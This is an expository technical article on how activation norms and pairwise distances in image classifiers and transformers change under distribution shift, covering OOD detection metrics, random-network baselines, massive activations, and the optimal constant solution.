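# Activation norms and pairwise distances under distribution shift: what they reveal about out-of-distribution inputs

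## Activations, distribution shift and what a diagnostic must show

A neural network computes its output through a series of intermediate vectors, called activations. When inputs stop resembling the training data, the lengths of these vectors and the distances between them often change. Researchers have tried to use this change to detect unfamiliar inputs or predict when the model will perform badly, partly because measuring it requires no labels.

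Image classifiers trained on photographs are much less accurate on drawings. ImageNet, the usual training set, holds more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a test set with 50 black-and-white sketches for each class. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" each class name and removed the bad results by hand. AlexNet, an early image network, classified only 12% of the sketches correctly, while random guessing would get 0.1%. Later networks do better, but still not well. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, each trained on ImageNet photographs by a different method. They scored between 66.5% and 75.1% on ordinary photographs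 and between 15.2% and 26.1% on the sketches.

Computing these accuracies requires the correct label for each image, which a company that runs the classifier on its users' uploads doesn't have. The company can still record the activations at every layer, measure their norms and pairwise distances, and compare them with those of the training photographs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, did this for a ResNet-50 and found that sketches tended to produce smaller activations than photographs in the later layers. Anyone with access to the network can therefore measure an effect of the shift without labels, but it is less obvious what the measurement is useful for.

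### Layers, vectors and distances

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. That result is the layer's activation for a particular input, a vector typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Work on classifiers focuses mostly on the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes a classifier as an encoder that produces the penultimate-layer vector h, followed by a linear step Wh + b that gives one score per class. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the largest probability is the model's confidence.

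Transformers, the networks behind current language models, carry a separate vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), and their layers add to that vector instead of replacing it:

h_next = h + Δ(h)

Here Δ(h) is the update that one layer computes from the running vector h, called the residual stream, and adds to it. *TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026) relies on this additive form when removing whole layers from a trained model. Deleting a layer removes one Δ, and the layers after it still receive a vector of the right size.

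The norm of an activation is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Euclidean distance between two activations is the norm of their difference. Their cosine depends only on their directions, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). For example, the two-entry vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 8) have norms 5 and 10. The distance between them is 5, and their cosine is 1 because b = 2a. The vector c = (4, −3) also has norm 5, but its cosine with a is 0 and its distance from a is about 7.1.

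One identity ties the three quantities together:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos(a, b)

Doubling every activation doubles every distance but leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. If distances grow under a shift, the activations may have spread out in new directions or only become longer, and we can't tell which from the distances alone.

The choice of points to measure between also matters. Sharma and colleagues measure the distance from the last token of a prompt to the earlier tokens of the same prompt, while detectors for image classifiers usually measure from a new image to the training images, or to the average training image of each class. These two distances don't necessarily rise and fall together.

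### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the data used to train the model or later adapt it, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The same images can therefore change status when the reference distribution changes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grade OOD datasets as near, mid or far by their distance from the training set in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model that embeds images and text together. They grade SVHN, a set of house-number images, as mid when the classifier was trained on the CIFAR image sets and as far when it was trained on TinyImageNet.

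Sketches are a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the labels keep their meaning, so a drawing of a magpie is still labelled "magpie". Kang and colleagues define this formally as a change in the distribution of inputs P(x) between training and test, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. In semantic shift, the test inputs belong to classes that were absent from training, so none of the classifier's labels is correct. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and gives a practical reason to monitor each. A system trained without bicycles should flag one as an unknown concept. If a system starts operating at night, the categories are the same as in training, but its performance will probably drop.

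The two are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles that then receives a cat. The cat belongs to a new class, but the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which would make the cat an odd-looking member of a known class. Which description fits depends on what the network learned in training as well as on the labels.

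Papers also define OOD differently. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID, because the classifier should be able to handle them, and reserves OOD for new classes. The drawn magpie is therefore ID under this definition, although it is OOD under the broader one above. Readers comparing detection results across papers have to check the definition first, because a detector that flags every sketch succeeds under the broader definition but fails under the one in *COOkeD*.

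Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are called near if they resemble the training data and far if they clearly differ from it. *COOkeD* defines near OOD inputs as those that differ only in having new classes, and far OOD inputs as those that also differ in appearance. For an ImageNet classifier, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) lists ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, two collections of objects outside the 1,000 classes, as typical near OOD sets, and textures, handwritten digits or house numbers as typical far ones. Yang and colleagues doubt that sets like OpenImage-O isolate the change of class, because images from another source may also differ in unintended ways. Their own set contains 31,807 images in 637 new classes, drawn from ImageNet's parent collection. They spent 20 hours selecting the classes by hand and another six checking for mislabelled images.

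### The missing reference for language models

ImageNet is public, so anyone can check what an ImageNet classifier was trained on. The pretraining data of most language models is huge, mixed and hidden from outside researchers. A benchmark that looks unusual may appear in that data many times.

Sharma and colleagues get around this in two ways. They train small transformers from scratch on straight-line functions whose coefficients lie between −1 and 1, then test them on wider ranges, so the boundary between ID and OOD is exact. For large models, they fine-tune a Llama model on mathematics, treat held-out mathematics problems as ID, and call other benchmarks OOD relative to that specialisation. This choice is reasonable, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover every sense of the term. "OOD" in such a study means "unlike the fine-tuning task", which is a weaker claim than "unlike anything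 the model was trained on".

A paper can also be inconsistent about which data it treats as in-distribution. The text of *TAPIOCA* names MMLU-Math, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, as the in-distribution test for its larger model (120 billion parameters), but the results table lists MMLU-Math as out-of-distribution.

### Unfamiliar, shifted or wrong

Someone might conclude from unusual activations that an input is unfamiliar, that a batch of inputs has shifted, or that the model will be wrong. Evidence for one of these conclusions is often poor evidence for the others.

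We can judge whether a single input is unfamiliar on its own, and check the answer by finding out where the input came from. Batch shift is a property of a whole collection, and it can be clear even when no single member stands out, as when a thousand photographs are each slightly darker than usual. Kang and colleagues measure batch shift by training a simple classifier to tell training images from test images, then averaging the probability it assigns to each test image being a test image. An average of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are perfectly separated.

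They also point out that a test set taken from the training set will score as heavily shifted if its images all share one feature, such as showing goldfish. It gets this score even though each photograph is familiar and the network will probably classify it well.

Checking whether a model's prediction is wrong requires labels. Yang and colleagues give an example of an input that a detector rates as less familiar but the model still classifies correctly. A ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of an ostrich correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and ViM, a detector that draws on the penultimate-layer activations, rates the picture as more familiar than 99% of their new-class images. When they zoom in on the ostrich, the network still predicts the right class with 98% confidence, but ViM rates the picture as more familiar than only 61.6% of the new-class images.

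The best of the twelve networks that Ozbulak and colleagues tested classified 26.1% of the sketches correctly, so an alarm that predicted an error for every sketch would be wrong about a quarter of the time for that network. The twelve networks also made errors on familiar inputs, misclassifying between 25% and 34% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

An input can also belong to a class the network was never trained on, and so be certain to get a wrong label, without producing unusual activations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small ResNet on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it images of dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its activations for the two overlapped heavily.

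Li and colleagues conclude from cases like this that measuring whether an input's activations lie far from those of the training data is different from determining whether the input came from another distribution. They see no easy fix, because training a classifier only to separate its own classes does not encourage it to learn the features that would identify out-of-distribution inputs. They acknowledge that such detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks. Their argument rules out a guarantee, but a measure could still work on the shifts that occur in practice, and only experiments on those shifts can show whether one does.

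### Scoring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

Most of those experiments report one of two numbers. Take a detector that gives each input an unfamiliarity score, with higher meaning more unusual, and suppose it produces these ten:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Photographs (ID) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Sketches (OOD) | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input. Five sketches and five photographs make 25 pairs. The sketch scores higher in all but two of them, where the sketches at 5 and 6 are paired with the photograph at 7, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score ID inputs as more unusual than OOD inputs. For the dogs in the example above, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance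 (distance to a class average, with each direction scaled by how much the training data vary along it) had an AUROC of 0.537.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five photographs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 7. The sketches at 5 and 6 are also accepted, so FPR95 is 40%. FPR stands for false positive rate. These papers usually count ID as the positive class, so an accepted sketch is a false positive.

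FPR95 depends heavily on the few strangest ID inputs. If the odd photograph had scored 9.5 instead of 7, AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.84, and FPR95 would double from 40% to 80%.

Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. Suppose 10 inputs in 1,000 are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It catches 6 of the 10 but also rejects 5% of the 990 ordinary inputs, about 50 false alarms.

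Both numbers also depend on what the detector is meant to find. Yang and colleagues mixed ImageNet sketches with photographs of new classes and scored several detectors on two tasks, averaging over 13 networks. The first task was to find the new classes, with all sketches counted as ID. The distance from an activation to its nearest neighbours among the training activations had an AUROC of 0.263, which means that in nearly three pairs out of four it was larger for the sketch of a known class than for the photograph of an unknown one. The model's softmax confidence did better, at 0.464, but was still below the 0.5 expected by chance. The second task was to find the inputs that the model got wrong. Softmax confidence rose to 0.768 on this task, while the nearest-neighbour distance reached only 0.472. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) had reported a similar weakness a year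 earlier, finding that detectors meant for new classes rely on changes of appearance and so tend to reject restyled pictures of classes that the model knows.

Yang and colleagues also applied detectors to five ResNet-50s with random weights, a control that any activation-based measure should face. An untrained network has no training distribution, so nothing is ID or OOD for it and the AUROC should be near 0.5. It was for photographs of new classes, but the detectors confidently flagged blurred images as OOD and passed noisy ones as ID. These scores seem to respond at least partly to properties of the pixels, independent of what a network has learned.

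## Norm and distance profiles, and how they look without any shift

Even untrained networks respond to blur and noise, so a change in activations means little until we know how norms and distances behave on ordinary inputs. Researchers usually summarise that behaviour as a profile, with one number per layer for a whole set of inputs. Write h_ℓ(x) for the activation that layer ℓ produces for input x. The norm profile of a set D of n inputs is the average norm at each layer:

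N_ℓ(D) = (1/n) Σ ‖h_ℓ(x)‖, summed over the inputs x in D

A norm profile describes the norms of a network's activations, and a distance profile describes the distances between pairs of activations. Both profiles change from layer to layer in almost any network, and in language models a single token's activation can have a norm a hundred times that of its neighbours.

### Three distances with one name

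Papers use "pairwise distance" for at least three different quantities. Sharma and colleagues use two of them. For their layer-by-layer plots they take the last token of a prompt, measure its distance to every earlier token of the same prompt, take the median, and average over 200 prompts. If T is the last token and t an earlier one, the profile is

W_ℓ(D) = average over prompts of [ median over t < T of ‖h_ℓ,T − h_ℓ,t‖ ]

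In an appendix they compare the last tokens of different prompts with each other, at the final layer L only:

B_L(D) = average over pairs i < j of ‖h_L(x_i) − h_L(x_j)‖

They use 50 prompts per benchmark for this, which makes 1,225 pairs.

W measures how far apart the tokens within one prompt are, and B measures how far apart whole prompts are. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, if every prompt in a benchmark ends with "Answer:", the last tokens of different prompts may be close together, which makes B small, while each last token is far from the words of its own question, which makes W large.

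Work on classifiers often measures distances between classes instead. In *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) found, for each image, the nearest image of another class and the farthest image of its own class, first among the inputs and then among the activations of the last convolutional layer. Other work uses the distance between class averages. Both methods need labels, so they can't be applied to unlabelled inputs.

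The result also depends on which token we use, whether we measure before or after a normalisation step, whether we take the mean or the median, and whether we report raw values or values relative to ID data. The last choice can change how we interpret a plot. Suppose ID inputs have a typical distance of 10 at layer 5 and 200 at layer 30, and OOD inputs have 12 and 240. The raw gap grows from 2 to 40, so the later layers seem to amplify the shift, but the ratio is 1.2 at both layers. Sharma and colleagues plot raw distances.

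### What can change a distance

By the identity in the previous section, the distance between two activations depends only on their norms and on the angle θ between them. Take a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4), which are at right angles, so their distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. Several changes to the pair are possible:

| Change to both vectors | Result | Norms | Distance | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0), (0, 4) | 3, 4 | 5 | 0 |
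| Double them | (6, 0), (0, 8) | 6, 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Rotate them by 90° | (0, 3), (−4, 0) | 3, 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Triple the first coordinate | (9, 0), (0, 4) | 9, 4 | 9.85 | 0 |
| Add (10, 0) | (13, 0), (10, 4) | 13, 10.8 | 5 | 0.93 |

Doubling both vectors gives nearly the same distance as stretching one coordinate, although doubling only changes the scale and stretching distorts the space. The rotation leaves the norms, distance and cosine unchanged, but the next layer would receive completely different numbers. Adding the same vector to both raises the norms and the cosine a lot but doesn't change the distance.

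The effect of rescaling a coordinate on distance also depends on which two points are compared. Tripling the first coordinate almost doubles the distance between (3, 0) and (0, 4), but the distance between (3, 0) and (3, 4) stays at 4 because those points differ only in the second coordinate.

A global scale factor can change a norm without changing how well the model distinguishes inputs, which is partly why Sharma and colleagues prefer B to the norm. The second row of the table shows that it can change a distance in the same way. Dividing the distance by the average norm, or reporting the cosine next to the distance, would remove the scale factor.

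### Distances shrink in random ReLU networks

Consider a plain network with random Gaussian weights and the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative entries with zero. ReLU halves the squared norm of a vector on average, and engineers usually make the weights larger to compensate, so that norms stay level from layer to layer. Angles still change. If the layers are very wide, two vectors at angle θ (in radians) come out of the next layer at an angle θ′ given by

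cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

Jakub and Nica derive this formula in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) and credit the underlying calculation to Cho and Saul (2009). Giryes and colleagues proved an equivalent result with an error bound.

After one ReLU layer, two vectors at right angles are 71.4° apart, since the cosine of their new angle is 1/π. The angle falls to 60.4° after two layers and about 29° after ten. This happens because ReLU outputs have no negative entries and so can never point in opposite directions. Even two exactly opposite inputs are at right angles after one layer. For vectors of norm 1 that start at right angles, the distance falls from 1.41 to 1.17 after one layer, 1.01 after two and 0.51 after ten. We should therefore expect a falling distance profile in a ReLU network before any training, and it is not a sign that the inputs are unusual.

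Giryes and colleagues also claimed that distances shrink most between vectors separated by a small angle. Images of the same class tend to be separated by small angles, so a random network would have pulled each class together without training. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*", found a sign error in that theorem. Corrected, and with weights that keep norms level, it reads

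‖x′ − y′‖² = ‖x − y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ (sin θ − θ cos θ) / π

The last term grows with the angle, so distances shrink most between vectors separated by wide angles. The squared distance halves for opposite vectors of equal norm and stays almost the same for nearly parallel ones. Random layers therefore do the opposite of what is useful for classification. The error did not affect the formula for angles.

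That formula also works fairly well for a trained network. Giryes and colleagues passed 30,000 pairs of inputs through a 19-layer ImageNet classifier. For pairs that started less than 45° apart, they expected angles to shrink by about 5% per layer, to 66% of the original after eight layers and 44% after sixteen. The measured ratios clustered very close to both values.

Real layers are not infinitely wide, and this makes the angles shrink faster. For small angles and layers of width n, Jakub and Nica obtain the approximation

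ln sin² θ′ ≈ ln sin² θ − (2/3π) θ − 2/n

The last term eventually makes the angle fall exponentially with the number of layers ℓ, rather than only in proportion to 1/ℓ. Two networks that differ only in their random weights also give different angles, because the variance of ln sin² θ grows by about 8/n per layer, where n is the width. After 30 layers at a width of 256, one standard deviation changes the angle by a factor of roughly 1.5. A single untrained network is therefore an unreliable baseline for a deep, narrow model.

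Other nonlinearities behave differently. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied random networks with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Norms settled within about four layers at a value that depends on the weights and biases but not on the input, while angles took about 20 layers to settle. All pairs of inputs converged when the weights were small relative to the biases, but even nearby inputs moved apart when the weights were large.

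A deep random tanh network quickly loses information about the norm of its input. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, however, halving every pixel value halves every activation at every layer, so a batch of dim images would have a low norm profile whether or not the training data included dim images.

### Norms grow along the residual stream

In transformers the norm usually rises with depth. Most current language models use a design called pre-norm, in which each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output F to the original:

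h_next = h + F(Norm(h))

After L layers, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and L updates. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates its norm by assuming that the updates have norm 1 and point in unrelated directions. Their squared norms then add up, so the total has a norm of about √L, or about 8 after 64 updates. The norm would stay level only if the updates pointed systematically against the stream, which *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues is unlikely in a space with so many dimensions.

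*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reaches the same conclusion in terms of variance, which is the squared norm divided by the number of entries if the entries average zero. In a pre-norm transformer, the variance rises linearly with the number of layers, because normalisation gives each layer an input of fixed length and the layer therefore adds an update of roughly fixed size. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) shows that without normalisation, the updates grow along with the residual stream and the variance is multiplied by some factor 1 + c at every layer. If the variance starts at 1, adding 0.1 at each of 40 layers brings it to 5, while multiplying by 1.1 at each layer brings it to about 45.

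Norms in trained models can exceed the √L estimate. An update of norm 1 barely changes the direction of a stream of norm 8, so a late layer has to write a larger update to have much effect, which increases the stream's norm further. In the experiments of *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of comparable models whose design removes the need for larger updates.

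Small design choices also change the typical norm. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rescales the stream by one over the square root of the number of updates so far, to keep its norm roughly constant. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead lets the model learn to write larger updates in deeper layers, and compares the variance of the stream across several designs on the same validation text. At 1.3 billion parameters, its method ended with 4 times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model and 14 times that of a design meant to suppress growth, or about 2 and 3.7 times the norm. We therefore can't tell whether a norm of 300 at layer 20 is high or low without knowing the same model's norms on ID data.

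Norms need not grow smoothly with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the angle between each layer's contribution and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, and found an abrupt change around the middle of the network. A bend halfway through a profile may therefore have more to do with the model than with the inputs.

Distances can grow at a different rate from norms. If a layer adds the same vector for every input, the activations get longer but the distances between them stay the same, as in the last row of the table. Only the part of the update that varies between inputs can increase those distances.

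### What normalisation removes

The usual normalisation step in recent models is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its norm and multiplies it by the square root of its number of entries, d:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

RMSNorm rescales every vector to norm √d, which is 64 for a vector with 4,096 entries. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, so it also removes any constant added to all of them. Both usually include a learned scale for each entry, which can make the norms differ slightly again.

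Before that scale, the distance between two vectors after RMSNorm depends only on the angle between them:

distance² = 2d (1 − cos θ)

A norm profile measured after normalisation is flat by construction, and a distance profile depends only on the angles between activations. The first four pairs in the table would all have a distance of 2. Two papers that report "the distance at layer 20" may therefore be measuring different quantities if one uses the residual stream and the other uses the normalised copy.

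Pre-norm language models normalise the final residual vector before computing the scores for the next token, so doubling that vector leaves the prediction essentially unchanged. A shift that only lengthened the final activations could not cause an error, however large the change in the norm profile.

In earlier layers the norm does matter, because it determines how far the next update turns the stream. An update of norm 5 at right angles to the stream turns it by 27° if the stream has norm 10, but by only 14° if it has norm 20. *Scaling Adaptive Depth* points out that a layer can match the size of its update to the stream only on average over tokens, so the update will be too small or too large for a token with an unusual norm. This is one way an unusual norm could affect the model's output, but the argument alone doesn't establish how often it happens.

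### A few tokens with enormous norms

Averages over tokens are also problematic because a handful of entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest, as Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They use "activation" for a single entry of the vector, and call it massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 entries in their short example were massive.

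Massive activations occur in regular locations. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in two of the vector's entries, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only on the first token, and in Mixtral 8x7B they also occur on words such as "and" and "of". They appear suddenly (at layer 2 in Llama 2 7B), stay almost constant through the middle layers, and fade in the last few.

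The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set these activations to zero in Llama 2 7B, at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy did not change when they instead set the activations to their average values, or when they set the same number of ordinary entries to zero. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the massive activations, but they act as constants, so the largest contribution to the norm of the first token contains almost no information about the prompt.

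Massive activations can easily distort a norm profile. An ordinary token in Llama 2 7B has a norm of very roughly 20, judging by the median entry, while the first token has a norm of about 3,000 from its two massive entries together. If there are no other massive activations, the mean norm is about 169 in a prompt with 20 tokens and about 26 in a prompt with 500. A longer prompt can therefore appear to have much smaller activations just because of its length.

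The mean also hides real changes. If the norm of every ordinary token in the 20-token prompt rose by 50%, the median norm would also rise by 50%, but the mean would rise by only 6%. The mean distance from the last token to earlier ones has the same problem, because the distance to the first token is also about 3,000. Sharma and colleagues use the median for their main plots and also show the mean for the larger model.

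Later work explains much of the pattern. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a sequence. Over 98% of them developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same transformation to it in every prompt and steer it towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward layers amplify. A few late layers then add nearly opposite values and cancel the spike. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger down to a single entry in the feed-forward layer's input, at a fixed position in each model.

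Measuring after normalisation does not solve the problem, because the massive entries dominate the norm and dividing by it shrinks everything else in the vector almost to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, after normalisation, the vectors for the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B all pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines close to 1, although they had differed before the amplifying layer.

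The size of the spikes is a poor guide to the quality of a model. The same researchers trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied one setting at a time. They scored them by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Setting | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 520 | 9.8 |
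| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training data | 1,848 | 9.5 |

A second kind of outlier affects nearly all tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 entries in Llama 2 7B that are moderately large for many tokens in most texts, and none of them coincided with the massive ones. Names for the two kinds vary between papers. According to *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026), names for the moderate kind include "outlier feature", "normal outlier" and plain "outlier", and the extreme kind is also called "massive outlier" and "activation spike". If a moderate outlier has about the same value for every token, it raises all norms and cosines but largely cancels out of the distances.

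### Controls for a comparison

Most of these effects differ between two sets of prompts for reasons unrelated to how unfamiliar the prompts are. Length is the easiest to control, by comparing prompts with the same number of tokens. Truncation alone does not equalize length. Sharma and colleagues cut prompts at 512 tokens to compare last tokens, but that limit leaves both a 40-token question and a 400-token passage unchanged. Truncation can also leave the last token in the middle of a sentence, where the model's task differs from answering a question.

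Prompts should have the same format too, ideally the same template with the same final token. A multiple-choice question has line breaks and option letters that an open question lacks, and in some models the line breaks alone add massive activations. This difference in format would produce a gap between two benchmarks even if the model knew both equally well. The choice of questions can also produce a gap. For the same comparison, Sharma and colleagues took the first 50 items of each benchmark in order, so that others could repeat the measurement. If a benchmark is sorted by subject, those 50 may all come from one subject and lie closer together than the benchmark as a whole.

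The first token is best left out, or at least reported separately, because many models start every prompt with the same special token. That token can attend only to itself, so its activation is identical for ID and OOD prompts at every layer, and including it can only dilute a difference between them. Other tokens with massive activations need the same treatment and can be identified with a threshold on the norm.

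Researchers can run the same inputs through an untrained copy of the network. If the copy shows the same gap between ID and OOD inputs, the gap comes from the inputs and the architecture and has little to do with training. This check requires several random seeds because the angles vary so much between random networks. The untrained copy also lacks the massive activations that the trained model has learned, so it can't be used to measure how much of a gap comes from them. To measure that, researchers can split the ID prompts by length or format and see how far apart the two groups' profiles are.

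## Why unfamiliar inputs often shrink activations in classifiers

By 2023, several groups had reported that image classifiers tend to produce activation vectors with smaller norms for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) lists examples from object recognition, face recognition and person search. When Park and colleagues trained a network with weight decay, its activations became smaller overall, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images remained. This result suggests that a common explanation, repeated in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), is incomplete. It held that training forces a network to produce large activations for its training images.

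### A layer loses part of an unfamiliar activation

Kang and colleagues attribute unfamiliar images' smaller activations to their direction. A trained layer's weights act strongly on inputs along a few directions and weakly on the rest. Activations from training images lie mostly along the strong directions, while those from unfamiliar images lie partly outside them. The layer removes most of the part that lies outside, so its output is smaller.

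Suppose a layer keeps the first two coordinates of its input and drops the third. A familiar activation (3, 4, 0) comes out as (3, 4), so its norm stays at 5. An unfamiliar activation (0, 3, 4) also has norm 5, but comes out as (0, 3), which has norm 3. The layer's gain, the norm of its output divided by the norm of its input, is 1 for the familiar activation and 0.6 for the unfamiliar one.

A second layer can shrink the unfamiliar activation again, but only if it preserves different directions from the first, because dropping the third coordinate twice would change nothing. If the second layer keeps only the component along the familiar output (3, 4), the familiar activation's norm stays at 5 and the unfamiliar one's falls from 3 to 2.4. These small losses compound in a deep network. If each of ten layers shrinks an unfamiliar activation by 10% relative to a familiar one, its norm falls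 by about 65% relative to the familiar one's.

Layers also add biases, which don't depend on the input. As the part of the output that depends on the input shrinks, the biases make up more of the total. If the final score is 2h + 1, where h is the norm after the second layer, the score is 11 for the familiar input and 5.8 for the unfamiliar one. For any input with h = 0, the score would be 1.

The activations of very unfamiliar inputs should therefore lie near a common point, the activation that the constants produce on their own. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) had already used distance from a single point to measure how unfamiliar an input is, for example to separate ImageNet photographs from faces, which were the familiar data.

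### What the measurements cover

Kang and colleagues checked this mechanism on a four-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs by increasing amounts. At each layer they multiplied the activation φ by the weights W and computed

ratio = (average ‖Wφ‖² over shifted images) / (average ‖Wφ‖² over training images)

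A ratio of 0.25 means the norm has roughly halved. In the later layers, the ratio fell as rotation or noise increased, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. Dimmer inputs can't explain this, because rotating a digit barely changes the norm of its pixels and adding noise usually increases it. The ResNet-50 that produced smaller activations for sketches also did so for ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other artistic styles.

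They also measured how much of an activation lies along the top singular directions of the weights, the input directions that W stretches most:

share = ‖part of φ along those directions‖² / ‖φ‖²

In the three-coordinate example, the share of squared norm in the favoured directions is 1 for (3, 4, 0) and 9/25, or 0.36, for (0, 3, 4). In the networks tested, this share fell as the shift increased, as the mechanism requires. But it was measured at only one layer of each network, and the shrinkage compounds only if unfamiliar activations miss the favoured directions at layer after layer.

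### The optimal constant solution

To find out what a network outputs when only the constants are left, Kang and colleagues set the input's contribution at a late layer to zero and ran the remaining layers. The output was close to what they call the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best single prediction for a network that ignores its input:

OCS = the prediction f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

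Here L is the training loss and y_1 to y_N are the training labels. If 70% of the training images show cats and 30% show dogs, a classifier's OCS is "70% cat, 30% dog" for every image. For a network trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, the OCS is the average training label.

They then tested whether predictions move towards the OCS under shift on eight datasets. Seven contain images: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, furniture, skin lesions, faces, and two collections whose test images show new subclasses of the training classes. The eighth contains Amazon reviews, with reviews by other users as the shifted data. Predictions moved closer to the OCS as the shifted data became easier to tell apart from the training data, and this trend was fairly consistent across datasets.

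This evidence is broader than the evidence for shrinking activations, which comes from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and faces. The eight-dataset comparison measured only outputs. In the review experiment, the only one on text, Kang and colleagues strengthened the shift by keeping only the shifted reviews that the model misclassified. Models are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the average prediction closer to the OCS.

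A classifier's predictions could move toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) because its scores shrink, without any special role for the network's constants. Equal scores give equal probabilities, which match the OCS if the classes are balanced. Networks that predict both a mean and a variance are a better test, because shrinking outputs alone would lower the predicted variance. Instead, it rose with the shift.

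The optimal constant solution (OCS) depends on the loss, so a designer can choose the network's default output on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible choice: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. Always picking the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the OCS predicts a higher reward for abstaining. The network abstained more often as they added noise. An ordinary classifier, whose training labels never include "abstain", almost never abstained.

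### What the theorems assume

The proofs in the same paper concern a simplified network with ReLU layers and no biases. Such a network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The network outputs one number, whose sign gives one of two labels, and its inputs have norm at most 1. Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

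Proposition 4.1 gives a lower bound on activation norms for familiar inputs. Suppose the label (+1 or −1) times the output is at least γ for every training example, and the layers together can multiply a norm by at most C₀. Each training activation must then have a norm of at least about γ/C₀, because otherwise the later layers couldn't produce the required output. With enough training data, the average norm for new inputs from the same distribution is nearly as large.

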